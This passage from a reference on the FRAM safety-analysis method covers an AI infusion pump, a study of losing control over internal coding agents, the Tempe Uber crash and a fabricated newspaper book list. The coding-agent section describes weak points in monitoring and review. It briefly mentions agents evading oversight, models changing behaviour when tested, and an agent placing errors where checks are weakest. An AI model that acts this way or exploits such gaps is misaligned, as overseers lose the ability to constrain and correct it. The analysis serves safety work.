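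Spoken orders raise a similar problem. In an emergency, a doctor may tell a nurse to start a drug and write the prescription afterwards. The written procedure makes the prescription a precondition for the infusion, but in practice the spoken order starts the infusion and the prescription becomes a record of it. If the pump requires an electronic prescription, it will delay urgent treatment. If it does not, it may run on an instruction that nobody can check, and the prescription written later may differ from what the patient received. FRAM does not determine which is better, but with it designers see the choice before staff have to work around the pump.

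### Three methods for one pump

The project also examined its scenarios with two other methods. In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), analysts break a task into small steps and identify the errors a person could make at each step and what makes them likely. Bow-tie analysis uses a diagram with a hazard in the middle, barriers meant to prevent it on one side, and barriers meant to limit the harm on the other. The table draws on the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, which gives a typical finding for each method.

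| Method | Typical finding for the pump | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| FRAM | Prescriptions are often incomplete, for understandable reasons | Rare events with severe consequences |
| SHERPA | A nurse prints the right label and sticks it on the wrong syringe | Technical faults, such as a network failure |
| Bow-tie analysis | The pump acts as if it had permission to depart from clinical guidelines when nobody has given it | Everyday trade-offs and the psychology behind errors |

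The bow-tie finding is probably the most serious of the three, and a FRAM analyst could easily miss it. At the highest level of autonomy, the pump can ask for authority to go beyond the guidelines, so it is very important whether it can wrongly conclude that it has that authority. Hospital staff could not describe this failure from experience because they do not yet work with such a pump. A bow-tie analyst starts from the hazard, and so would consider this failure early and ask which barrier stops the pump.

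SHERPA finds slips that a FRAM model may be too coarse to show. A FRAM model would not show the mislabelled syringe unless the analysts broke down a function such as "prepare the infusion". But SHERPA deals with human error, and York's examples of what it doesn't cover include a software update that cancels the pump's pending request for more authority.

These differences are weaker evidence than a table may suggest. York's guidance states that nobody can compare such methods without confounding. Two analysts using the same method get different results, and an analyst who applies several methods in turn learns about the system along the way. An expert may also raise a problem for reasons unrelated to the method. The comparison is therefore based on what each method leads people to look for, and it uses the findings as illustrations, not as counts of what each method found or missed.

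FRAM and SHERPA also overlap more than the examples imply. A SHERPA team includes front-line staff, who could report that time pressure leads to incomplete prescriptions. SHERPA analysts would then look for ways to make the omission less likely, while FRAM analysts would also ask who makes up for it now and whether anyone will still do so once the pump arrives.

Using each method for a different purpose would also suit the invented hospital. With SHERPA, its analysts would probably find that the pharmacist can check a dose against a passage meant for other patients. A bow-tie diagram would show that the kidney result is a barrier against an overdose and that the ten-second waiting limit can remove it. With FRAM, they could connect both weaknesses to the rush before the drug round. The bow-tie diagram would be the quickest of the three analyses and would be enough to justify changing the waiting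 limit.

### Other clinical studies

FRAM studies of hospital care are common, but few concern AI. McMillan (2026) lists applications in human healthcare that include giving medicines, referral and diagnosis, sepsis, medical devices, handovers, discharge and follow-up care. Clinical AI is not on the list. The listed studies all cover work that staff already do, so their evidence about people is firmer than the driving studies' evidence about machines.

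Schutijser and colleagues, cited by McMillan, studied the double-checking of injected medicines and found the same skipped and superficial checks as at the animal hospital, with interruptions among the causes. A hospital that used a nurse's double check to catch an autonomous pump's mistakes would be relying on this same check, and analysts could observe it and rate its variability before the pump was installed.

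## A study of coding agents inside an AI company

AI companies use coding agents to write much of their own software. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues published a FRAM analysis of this work. Unlike the automated cars and autonomous pumps, these agents were already in daily use, but the analysts had no access to a company and worked from public documents.

The study examines how a company could lose control of an agent it uses internally. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers did not use bow-tie analysis because it traces harm to the failure of a part and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. For the infusion pump, however, bow-tie analysis produced what was probably the most serious finding.

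Carlucci and colleagues modeled a generic company, which they assembled from legislation and from safety frameworks, risk reports and blog posts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave it the safeguards these documents describe. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. A person reviews its code before it is merged, other models check its sessions, and staff read a small number of the flagged cases. The analysis covers what could go wrong while these safeguards work as designed.

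### Six functions and eighteen couplings

The four foreground functions come first in the table, followed by the two background functions. The system prompt is the agent's standing instructions.

| Function (performed by) | Input | Resource | Control | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent (developer) | code and explanation | – | coding standards; security training | task prompt; approvals during the session; pull request |
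| Generate and execute code changes (agent) | task prompt; codebase | computing budget; file and network access | approvals during the session; system prompt; permissions and sandbox settings | code and explanation; session logs |
| Integrate changes into the codebase (automated tests and human reviewer) | pull request | – | review requirements; risk score | deployed code; codebase |
| Monitor agent activity (monitoring models and analysts) | session logs; deployed code | logging infrastructure | alert thresholds; escalation criteria | risk score |
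| Provide infrastructure (platform engineers) | – | – | – | computing budget; file and network access; logging infrastructure |
| Set policies and permissions (safety team, security staff and leadership) | – | – | – | system prompt; permissions and sandbox settings; review requirements; alert thresholds; escalation criteria; coding standards; security training |

Each of the 18 items links one function to another. Eight of the couplings run between foreground functions, and several of these form a loop. The agent's code goes to the developer, who submits it as a pull request. Once merged, the code becomes part of the codebase, which the agent reads before its next task.

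The analysts set aside FRAM's assumption that technology varies little. They describe an agent whose output varies as often and as widely as a person's, but which works at machine speed and without the social accountability that restrains people. The agent's code ranges from correct to subtly wrong, and a wrong change may come with a reasonable-sounding explanation. They also see speed as a problem because very fast output can lead developers and reviewers to check less. In the invented hospital, an early draft gives the pharmacist more time, so early output can have opposite effects in two pipelines.

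### Where the variation meets

A reviewer deciding whether to merge a change has to combine the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review requirements and the monitor's risk score into one yes or no. Carlucci and colleagues single out this decision because it is the only point where four sources with different variability determine whether code enters the codebase. Counting couplings would not have identified it, since the merge function receives only three, because the agent's work arrives inside the pull request, while the agent's function receives seven. They also call the four sources independent, which is hard to reconcile with their findings about policy.

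The policy function supplies seven of the 18 couplings and reaches all four foreground functions. It sets the developer's coding standards, the agent's instructions and sandbox, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. If the people who set policy become more permissive, every safeguard can weaken at once. In the invented hospital example, the rush before the drug round has a similar effect on the search, the laboratory lookup and the pharmacist.

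Monitoring results can arrive after the merge. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring sessions after they end, and OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes. A late risk score can still help staff find and undo a bad change, but it cannot inform the decision to merge it. How often results arrive too late depends on how quickly changes are merged, which is not in the public documents. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents often merge their own pull requests and face few checks that can block a merge. A half-hour delay would matter far more there than in a team whose reviews take a day.

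The analysts list the risk score as a control on the merge, so the merge can proceed without it. A company could make the score a precondition instead, but every change would then have to wait for its score. According to SecurityBrief, a trade news site, faster monitoring could eventually let OpenAI check actions before the agent takes them.

Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns from these couplings by asking what happens when several functions are at the merely acceptable end of their range.

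### Controls that drift together

In the first pattern, each safeguard loosens for a sensible reason. Staff grant permission exceptions so work can proceed. They delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Review requirements stay the same while the number of pull requests grows, and nobody updates the system prompt after a model upgrade. These all result from the same pressures (productivity, tiresome alerts, and growing trust in the agent), and all reduce the margin of safety.

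Slightly relaxing several safeguards can let through many more harmful changes. Suppose the sandbox, the reviewer and the monitor each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes, independently of one another. One harmful change in 1,000 then gets past all three. If a year of small relaxations doubles each rate to 20 per cent, eight in 1,000 get through, which is eight times as many.

The table does not show what drives this drift. The analysts move the policy function to the foreground for this pattern, but it still has no input and nothing controls it. The same paper's analysis of responsibilities missing from published safety frameworks found the same gap. The frameworks describe safeguards but do not name anyone who keeps the policies behind them up to date, though such a person may exist inside the companies. An earlier diagram of code review, in the volume edited by Macedo and Pierce, includes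 the missing link, with a quality control team that collects review reports and issues advice that controls later reviews.

The public evidence is consistent with the pattern but doesn't confirm it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became rarer as output grew, but human review is only one safeguard. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. An Anthropic report from April 2026 had put the number at roughly 30 summaries a week. The two figures may count different things, but both suggest that people still review only tens of items a week while agents take on more of the work. Reading one flagged transcript in 2,000 could still be enough if the automated filters discard only harmless cases.

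To confirm the drift, a company would need dated records of its permission exceptions, alert thresholds and review quality, and regular tests with planted faults. The drift would be real if the safeguards loosened over the same months and caught fewer planted faults, but not if staff tightened one safeguard whenever another loosened, or if detection stayed steady as volume grew.

### A new model with old safeguards

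Policy drift causes damage over months, but a model upgrade can change the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitor's rules and thresholds still suit the previous model. Carlucci and colleagues suggest this could happen if staff get access to a new model before the company has finished testing it or adjusted the monitoring.

The analysts' diagram leaves out the upgrade. The invented hospital's table has a background function that supplies the model version, but none of the six functions here does. Adding "release a new model" would prompt the analysts to ask what has to happen first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes one such step, a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of a new model as an agent. In a FRAM model, this review would be a precondition for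 the release.

The closest published case is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, OpenAI found that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. The case supports the claim that tests designed around earlier models can miss a new model's failures, but it does not establish that alert thresholds were out of date.

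A theoretical argument also supports restricted release. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a bad update as a shock to every agent that shares the model, so running more agents does not diversify the risk. Giving the update to a few agents first reduces the number exposed. The paper's figures are illustrative.

A company could test the pattern by planting the same kinds of faults in sessions by the old and new models and comparing the share the monitor catches. If the share falls at the upgrade and recovers once engineers adjust the monitor, that would confirm the pattern. If it doesn't fall over several upgrades, that would mean the old settings carried over well enough. If it falls and stays low after the adjustment, that would suggest instead that the new model is harder to monitor under any settings.

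### Agent-written code as the baseline

The third pattern comes from the loop through the codebase. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, a reviewer accepts them, and they become the context for the agent's next task. Reviewers and automated checks evaluate later work partly by whether it resembles what is already there. If the agent has a systematic bias, that bias gradually enters the tests that are supposed to catch it.

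Lopopolo's team started with an empty repository in August 2025, and in five months its agents wrote about a million lines, including the tests, the review comments and the tools that check the code. The agents copied patterns already in the repository, even poor ones, and the code drifted. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up until they turned their standards into fixed rules and had agents scan the code for violations. Engineers can review most of the resulting corrections in under a minute.

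This supports the first half of the pattern, that agents reproduce what they find. It provides little evidence for the second half, because Lopopolo does not report whether the agent-written tests missed the agent's own mistakes. The team also damped the drift by having people decide the rules and agents write the software that enforces them. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows how well such a codebase will hold up over years.

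A useful experiment would compare the agent's tests with tests of the same code written by people who had not seen the agent's. Engineers would plant faults typical of the agent and count how many each set caught. If the agent's tests missed more, and the gap widened as its share of the codebase grew, the pattern would hold. The comparison should include code written by people, who also copy one another's habits, though different developers are less likely to share a blind spot than instances of the same model. Upgrading the model might interrupt the loop if the new one had different biases.

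### Explanations that anchor the reviewer

The reviewer receives the agent's code and its explanation together. A reviewer who reads the explanation first, or alongside the code, may check only whether the code does what the explanation claims, not whether it should. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. The problem can arise without deception, as when the agent wrongly judges a security check redundant and clearly explains its removal.

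Studies of other tasks disagree about whether explanations help people catch a model's errors, so their effect on code review needs its own test. Reviewers could examine changes with planted faults, with one group reading the explanation first and the other recording a judgement of the code before seeing it. Both groups would need to be tested with ample time and again when hurried. If the first group missed more faults even with ample time, reading the explanation first would be weakening the review. If the groups differed only when hurried, the cause would be workload, and a company should add reviewers before it changes the order of reading.

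The diagram could also represent the problem better by showing the code and the explanation as two outputs instead of one. A company could then model a review in which the code arrives first. That review would probably take longer, because a correct explanation helps a reviewer understand unfamiliar code.

### Evidence for an auditor

Regulations such as California's SB 53 require developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe safeguards at one moment. All four patterns concern safeguards that exist and gradually or suddenly stop working well. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that developers regularly report measurements of their operations. They suggest:

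- how much agent activity the monitoring covers, and how long staff take to intervene after an alert
- the number of agent-written pull requests relative to reviewers' capacity, with a sampled measure of review quality
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules

These measures suit the drifting controls best. To detect a bad upgrade, an auditor would also need the dates of model releases to compare with changes in the figures. Detecting the codebase pattern would require the share of tests written by the agent, which none of the measures covers. Some measures could also improve for the wrong reason. Exceptions to a rule become rarer when the company relaxes the rule, and staff respond faster when the monitor raises fewer alerts.

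Publishing exact figures could expose weaknesses, so the proposal has two tiers. The public would see aggregated or redacted indicators, and a designated auditor would receive the full data in confidence. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies currently disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. Outsiders therefore cannot compare one company with another.

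Auditors with access to a company's offices could collect the evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A single visit can find such weaknesses but cannot track review quality over time. The paper recommends continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter, which would show whether review quality is falling. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of large developers, but the audit covers compliance with the law, and a company could comply while its reviewers caught fewer faults each month.

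### Work the analysts did not see

FRAM is meant to model work-as-done, but Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the public documents they used describe work-as-imagined. The two can differ greatly. In their generic company, a person ordinarily has to review agent-written code before it is merged. On Lopopolo's team, people may review pull requests but do not have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. That team was building an internal test product, so its practice may not extend to a company's most sensitive code. An analyst observing the team would still have to replace the human reviewer in the merge function with another agent and rethink the anchored reviewer pattern.

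The model has no preconditions or time limits, and it omits reviewers' time as a resource because the analysts considered it always available. But their account of how controls drift depends on pull requests competing for a fixed amount of reviewers' attention. Including reviewers' time in the model would have connected the growing workload directly to the merge decision.

The study gives no likelihoods and does not rank its patterns. It describes this as deliberate, since estimates from public documents would look more precise than they are. A company with incident histories and review data could rank the patterns, but until one does, the study gives a safety team no basis for deciding which to address first. The model also has no function for reversing a change or halting the agent, although both are part of the definition of loss of control. It can help identify how a harmful change might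 enter the codebase, but not whether the company could remove it in time.

The analysts discarded two other patterns. In one, confidential information left the company as a by-product of other activity, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, decay in the software that runs the safeguards, turned out to be an ordinary software maintenance problem. A language model suggested candidate patterns and helped identify the couplings, so the four remaining patterns are best treated as hypotheses. Another team might have arrived at a different set.

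### An agent that works against its checks

FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues state that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption, but their four patterns can occur without any intent to evade monitoring.

The assumption matters because functional resonance depends on variations happening to coincide. In the invented hospital, the evening rush makes late kidney results and hurried reviews coincide, and the logs can show how often. An agent working against its checks would deliberately place its errors where the checks were weak. Past frequencies would then be a poor guide to future ones, and the weakest check would matter more than the average one. People's ordinary adjustments would also protect less, because they developed in response to honest mistakes.

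Companies can no longer safely assume that every internal agent acts in good faith. Charnock and colleagues cite recent incidents in which weaknesses in monitoring and containment allowed agents to evade oversight. Pistillo and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models trained to be misaligned. Steady audit figures could therefore mean either that an agent is behaving well or that the figures no longer capture what it does.

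Some developers test this case differently, by instructing an agent to misbehave in a controlled setting and measuring whether the monitors catch it. A FRAM model can help them decide when to repeat the test, for example after a model upgrade or a run of new permission exceptions. It cannot replace the test, because an analyst cannot estimate from everyday variation how a determined opponent would act.

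## Two incidents read with the method

The studies of cars, pumps and coding agents all looked for harm that had not yet happened, and nobody appears to have published a FRAM analysis of an AI incident. The closest work is the coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues.

Other methods have got a little further. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arranged them in fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to events that could have caused it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends Causality Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which starts from a model of who or what controls each part of a system. Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still calls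 incident analysis in AI safety "nascent".

The two readings below are this reference's own. They rest on public records, and nobody involved in either incident has checked them.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone. These facts come mainly from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

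Five foreground functions cover the events.

| Function (performed by) | Input | Other aspects | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify objects (software) | sensor readings | – | object's class and position |
| Predict a path (software) | object's class and position | resource: earlier positions; control: the goals allowed for each class | predicted path |
| Decide on braking (software) | predicted path | control: braking limits; one-second delay | braking; alert |
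| Monitor the road (operator) | view of the road; alert | control: phone ban; correction from supervisors | steering or braking by hand |
| Supervise operators (managers) | cabin video; colleagues' reports | – | correction from supervisors |

The background includes the engineers' choice of rules for predicting paths and braking, and the managers' decision that one operator per car was enough.

The software recorded what it did in fractions of a second, and a camera facing the operator recorded where she looked.

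| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian as a "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Class changes to "other"; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted to stay still or to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
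| 2.6 | Class changes to "bicycle"; predicted to stay still, then to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Class changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Class changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; emergency recognised and braking withheld for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still withheld | Looks up |
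| 0.2 | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Control passes to the operator | Steers left, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Following the couplings in the car

The software kept detecting the pedestrian but kept changing its classification of her. Some variation of this kind is ordinary in a system under development, but a design rule amplified it. Each time the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. The uncertain classification therefore made the predicted path uncertain too.

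Under a second rule, the software never assigned a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted the crossing from the woman's movement, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

The prediction therefore became correct only 1.2 seconds before the impact. In the rating scheme used earlier, the output was imprecise for more than four seconds and then precise but too late. Uber's engineers had designed the braking function to wait one second before any hard braking because they were worried about false alarms. This delay probably mattered less than the lost positions, because the software could only build up its braking gradually. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within its limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. That might have made her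 injuries less severe, but the car would still have hit her.

During that second, Uber relied on the operator to act, but the software sent her no alert, so the coupling between the two functions carried no signal until 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had not seen the four seconds of changing classifications either, because the tablet in the car displayed only the route and the car's movement.

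An attentive operator could have stopped in time without any alert. According to the NTSB, she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react. The lower figure is probably about a second too low, because it appears to subtract the whole 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop. A car braking that hard from 44 mph travels only about 70 feet, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking.

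The coupling from supervision was also weak. Managers could watch the cabin videos but seldom did, and investigators found no evidence that anybody had watched hers. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but it was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same trip and the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, more than five times as long as just before the impact. Nothing happened, so the only record of the lapse was a video that nobody was watching. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The evidence on human review suggests that long runs without trouble make people watch less closely. Such runs also give managers little reason to check.

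### Ordinary variation, design gaps and lapses

Looking for ordinary variation can make a bad design or a broken rule seem more excusable than it was. In Tempe, four things do count as ordinary:

- the software was sometimes unsure what an object was
- operators sometimes glanced away from the road
- people crossed the road away from crosswalks
- the software sometimes raised false alarms

Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber trained them with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The company had therefore prepared its staff for a hazard that its software had no rule for. The missing rule and the rule that discarded earlier positions are both design gaps.

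Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. These were real technical problems, but Uber did not replace all the functions it had disabled. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, but independent track tests by Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

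The operator streamed a television programme throughout the trip and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, although Uber banned phones. This was a lapse, not one of Hollnagel's approximate adjustments, because watching television did not help with any part of her work. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule, so managers knew that the ban alone did not work. Uber dismissed nine of those operators and retrained the other nine.

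Dropping the second operator is harder to classify. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while another noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person because a tablet had made note-taking easier and the change let it run more cars. Companies make such savings all the time. This one would have been reasonable if something else had kept the remaining operator attentive, but nothing did.

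### The reading and the Board's finding

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

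The human factors website Visual Expert calls this division highly surprising, because the investigators accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation yet put the operator's failure to monitor first. Green adds in *Death By Uber 1* that prosecutors charged the operator while Uber escaped liability. The criticism is fair insofar as her inattention was predictable. It is less convincing as a defence of her streaming, which went well beyond letting her eyes wander, although the investigators described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

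A FRAM analyst would describe an operator whom nobody was checking, software that relied on her without alerting her, and a prediction rule that produced its warning too late for anything except an alert driver to respond, without ranking these functions. This description makes it easier to see why a replacement operator would have been in much the same position. It is less useful to a court or a regulator, which has to decide who should have acted differently.

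The FRAM reading shows how the parts affected one another, especially how a changing label led to a late prediction, and it gives a reason to study the trips on which nobody died. It adds no cause that the investigators missed, and nearly all of its facts come from them. They also describe the successive removal of safeguards, and an analyst drawing a bow-tie diagram would list the same ones. The crash is also not a pure case of functional resonance, in which no part has failed. Either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have prevented it. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software also prevented it, classifying the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact.

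### The summer reading list

In May 2025, two American newspapers printed a summer supplement that recommended books that did not exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) gives two examples credited to real authors, *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir. Logan's *Chicago Sun-Times CEO sorry for AI-generated 'summer books list'* quotes an apology by Melissa Bell, chief executive of the Sun-Times's owner, Chicago Public Media, who said ten of the fifteen titles were false.

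A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, assembled the supplement with AI in February. King Features, a company that sells comics and articles to newspapers, distributed it. The Inquirer printed it on 15 May and the Sun-Times on 18 May. At each step, someone could have checked the list.

| Function (performed by) | What is publicly known about the check | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Write the supplement (freelance writer) | He says he usually checks his sources but missed these errors | Varying |
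| Edit and distribute it (King Features) | The company cites a strict AI policy and says he did not disclose his use of AI; it has not described any editing | Unknown |
| Buy it (Sun-Times circulation department) | Staff trusted the supplier's standards | Replaced by trust |
| Print it (Sun-Times) | Nobody at the owner reviewed it | Absent |
| Print it (Inquirer) | The newsroom took no part in editing or production | Absent from the newsroom |

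The writer's check is the only one that clearly varied. He told The Atlantic, in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he usually checks the source of a quotation and thought he had done so. Fortune (2025) reports that he did not double-check what the AI produced. His own account is the only evidence that he normally checks sources, so a FRAM analyst would want to see his earlier work before accepting it.

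The Sun-Times had no check on the section whose performance could vary. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes the owner's marketing chief as saying that nobody there had reviewed the section and that, historically, nobody reviewed the inserts it bought. This practice seems to predate the paper's recent 20 per cent cut in editorial staff, reported in Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), so the cut does not explain the missing check. Time pressure is also unlikely to explain it, since about three months passed between the writing and the printing, although the public accounts do not establish when King Features delivered the pages.

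The newspapers' staff assumed that somebody upstream was doing the editing. According to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, the circulation department made the deal to save money and trusted the supplier to be as rigorous as the paper. Bell counted her quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes. King Features had an AI policy, but if the company relied on writers to disclose their use of AI, the policy worked only when they did so.

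An analyst who listed "checked supplement" as a precondition for printing in a FRAM model would find that no function at either newsroom produced it. But an editor would find the same gap in a minute by asking "who has checked this?"

Functional resonance is therefore a poor explanation of this case, in which one person's lapse could reach readers because no later step was certain to stop it. The method is more useful for explaining why the arrangement had seemed safe. A writer who picks books from publishers' catalogues may choose badly, but is unlikely to invent ten titles. Trusting bought material may have worked well enough while people wrote it themselves. When the writer began to use AI, the kind of error changed, but the buyers still treated his work as a stable background function. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has published a comparison with earlier supplements.

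The remedy also depends on whether a check varies or is absent. King Features dropped the writer, which removed one source of error without adding a check. Reminding other writers to be careful would reduce the variation but would not prevent every lapse. The Sun-Times promised new policies, and the Inquirer's editor said the paper was looking for ways to vet supplements better. If either paper assigns an editor to read bought pages, it will add the missing function, and FRAM can then be used to examine how well that editor reads on a busy day.

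### The records an investigation needs

An investigator can reconstruct the Tempe crash in far more detail than the reading list because the car recorded its own operation. Investigating an AI pipeline requires six kinds of record. The table compares what became public in the two cases.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Tempe crash | Reading list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the model received | Sensor data, the nearest equivalent | None |
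| Retrieved passages | Whether the model had the evidence | Not applicable | None, nor whether the tools searched the web |
| Model version | Which system produced the output | Exact software version | Names of tools only |
| Tool timings | What arrived late | Timings to a fraction of a second | None |
| Review times | How closely a person looked | Video of the operator's gaze | None |
| Comparable runs that went well | What was different this time | Totals and a few details | None |

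PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* cites the Washington Post as reporting that the reading list's writer used tools like ChatGPT and Claude. This does not establish which model invented the books or what he asked it. If he asked for real titles and the model made some up, the fault lay in the drafting. But the same page could have resulted if he asked for a sample list to fill in later and forgot to replace it. Trying a similar prompt on a current model would not settle this, since outputs vary between runs and vendors replace their models.

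Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, note that people outside an organisation seldom know the exact causes of an AI incident, so analysts have to infer likely ones from public reports. Aviation, by contrast, has long had mandatory reporting that includes analysis.

FRAM depends most on records of comparable runs that went well, which investigators are least likely to have. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The most useful records would be of trips on which somebody crossed at night away from a crosswalk and was unharmed. If the software often kept changing its classification of the person on those trips and the operator braked, operators had been compensating for a persistent weakness, and the crash happened when one of them failed to. If the classification usually stayed the same, a person pushing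 a bicycle was an unusual case that happened to coincide with a distracted operator. The first finding would make operators' attention the urgent problem on every trip, while the second would lead engineers to look for other unusual objects.

The NTSB report does not settle this. It summarizes 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, but those are also trips on which something went wrong. Uber's records of supervision have the same bias. Managers said they spot-checked cabin videos at random, but the company kept a record only when a check found an infraction. Eighteen operators broke the phone rule, but the records don't show whether managers made 20 checks or 2,000.

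An operator of an AI pipeline can avoid this gap by keeping ordinary runs as well as bad ones. At forty answers an evening, the invented hospital would produce about 3,600 in three months. It could keep them all, with restricted access because they contain patients' details. A busier service could keep a random sample and add every run that a reviewer corrected or sent back. Keeping runs for three months would barely have been long enough for the reading list, which the writer put together in February and readers questioned in May.

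## How reliable the analysis is

Another analyst reading the records of the Tempe crash might have listed other functions and followed other couplings. Whether that matters depends on the method's reliability and validity. A method is reliable if different people, or the same person on different days, get the same result with it. It is valid if the result is good enough for its purpose. A method must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough, because analysts could get the same wrong result every time.

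### Would two analysts build the same model?

Nobody had formally tested FRAM's reliability or validity before Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler examined both in 2022, using the overtaking model. They thought two users, or one user on two occasions, would probably build different models of the same work, because the method has no standard for how much information to include or how finely to divide the work, and the result depends on the team and its experts. They considered the usual repeat test unsuitable, especially for large models, and recommended combining documents, interviews, observation, simulation and workshops instead.

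This advice may improve a model, but it does not show whether analysts agree. Other researchers have run repeat tests on comparable methods for studying whole systems, and Grabbe's team recommends such tests for small FRAM models.

A simple repeat test could have a second analyst model the invented hospital from the same interviews. Suppose this analyst found 20 couplings, 15 of which matched the 22 in the first model. The two models would then contain 27 different couplings and share 15 of them, or 56 per cent. Someone would have to match the couplings by meaning, since two analysts may name the same item differently or split a function in different places. Those differences matter little, but an analyst who left out the coupling from the kidney result to the pharmacist's review would probably miss part of how the overdose got through.

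### Testing the overtaking model's predictions

A FRAM model has no single outcome to compare with reality, so Grabbe's team tested individual couplings. Disturbing one function should change the functions directly downstream of it but not unconnected ones.

Forty people each drove nine times in a simulator, three times in each of three conditions: behind a car in clear weather, behind a lorry, and in fog and rain. In each condition, one drive was undisturbed, one had the vehicle ahead braking, accelerating and weaving, and one had oncoming cars travelling at 120 km/h instead of 100. Half the drivers also had a countdown that pushed them to overtake early. The researchers measured actions such as lane keeping from driving data, and drivers rated their own perception and judgement after each drive.

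The researchers counted a function as changed if the drivers' results moved by more than a limit they treated as everyday fluctuation. The table shows how often the model's predictions were right.

| Condition | Erratic vehicle ahead | Faster oncoming cars |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, behind a car | 79% | 53% |
| Behind a lorry | 75% | 27% |
| Fog and rain | 64% | 53% |
| Clear weather, with countdown | 79% | 47% |
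| Behind a lorry, with countdown | 79% | 67% |
| Fog and rain, with countdown | 68% | 53% |

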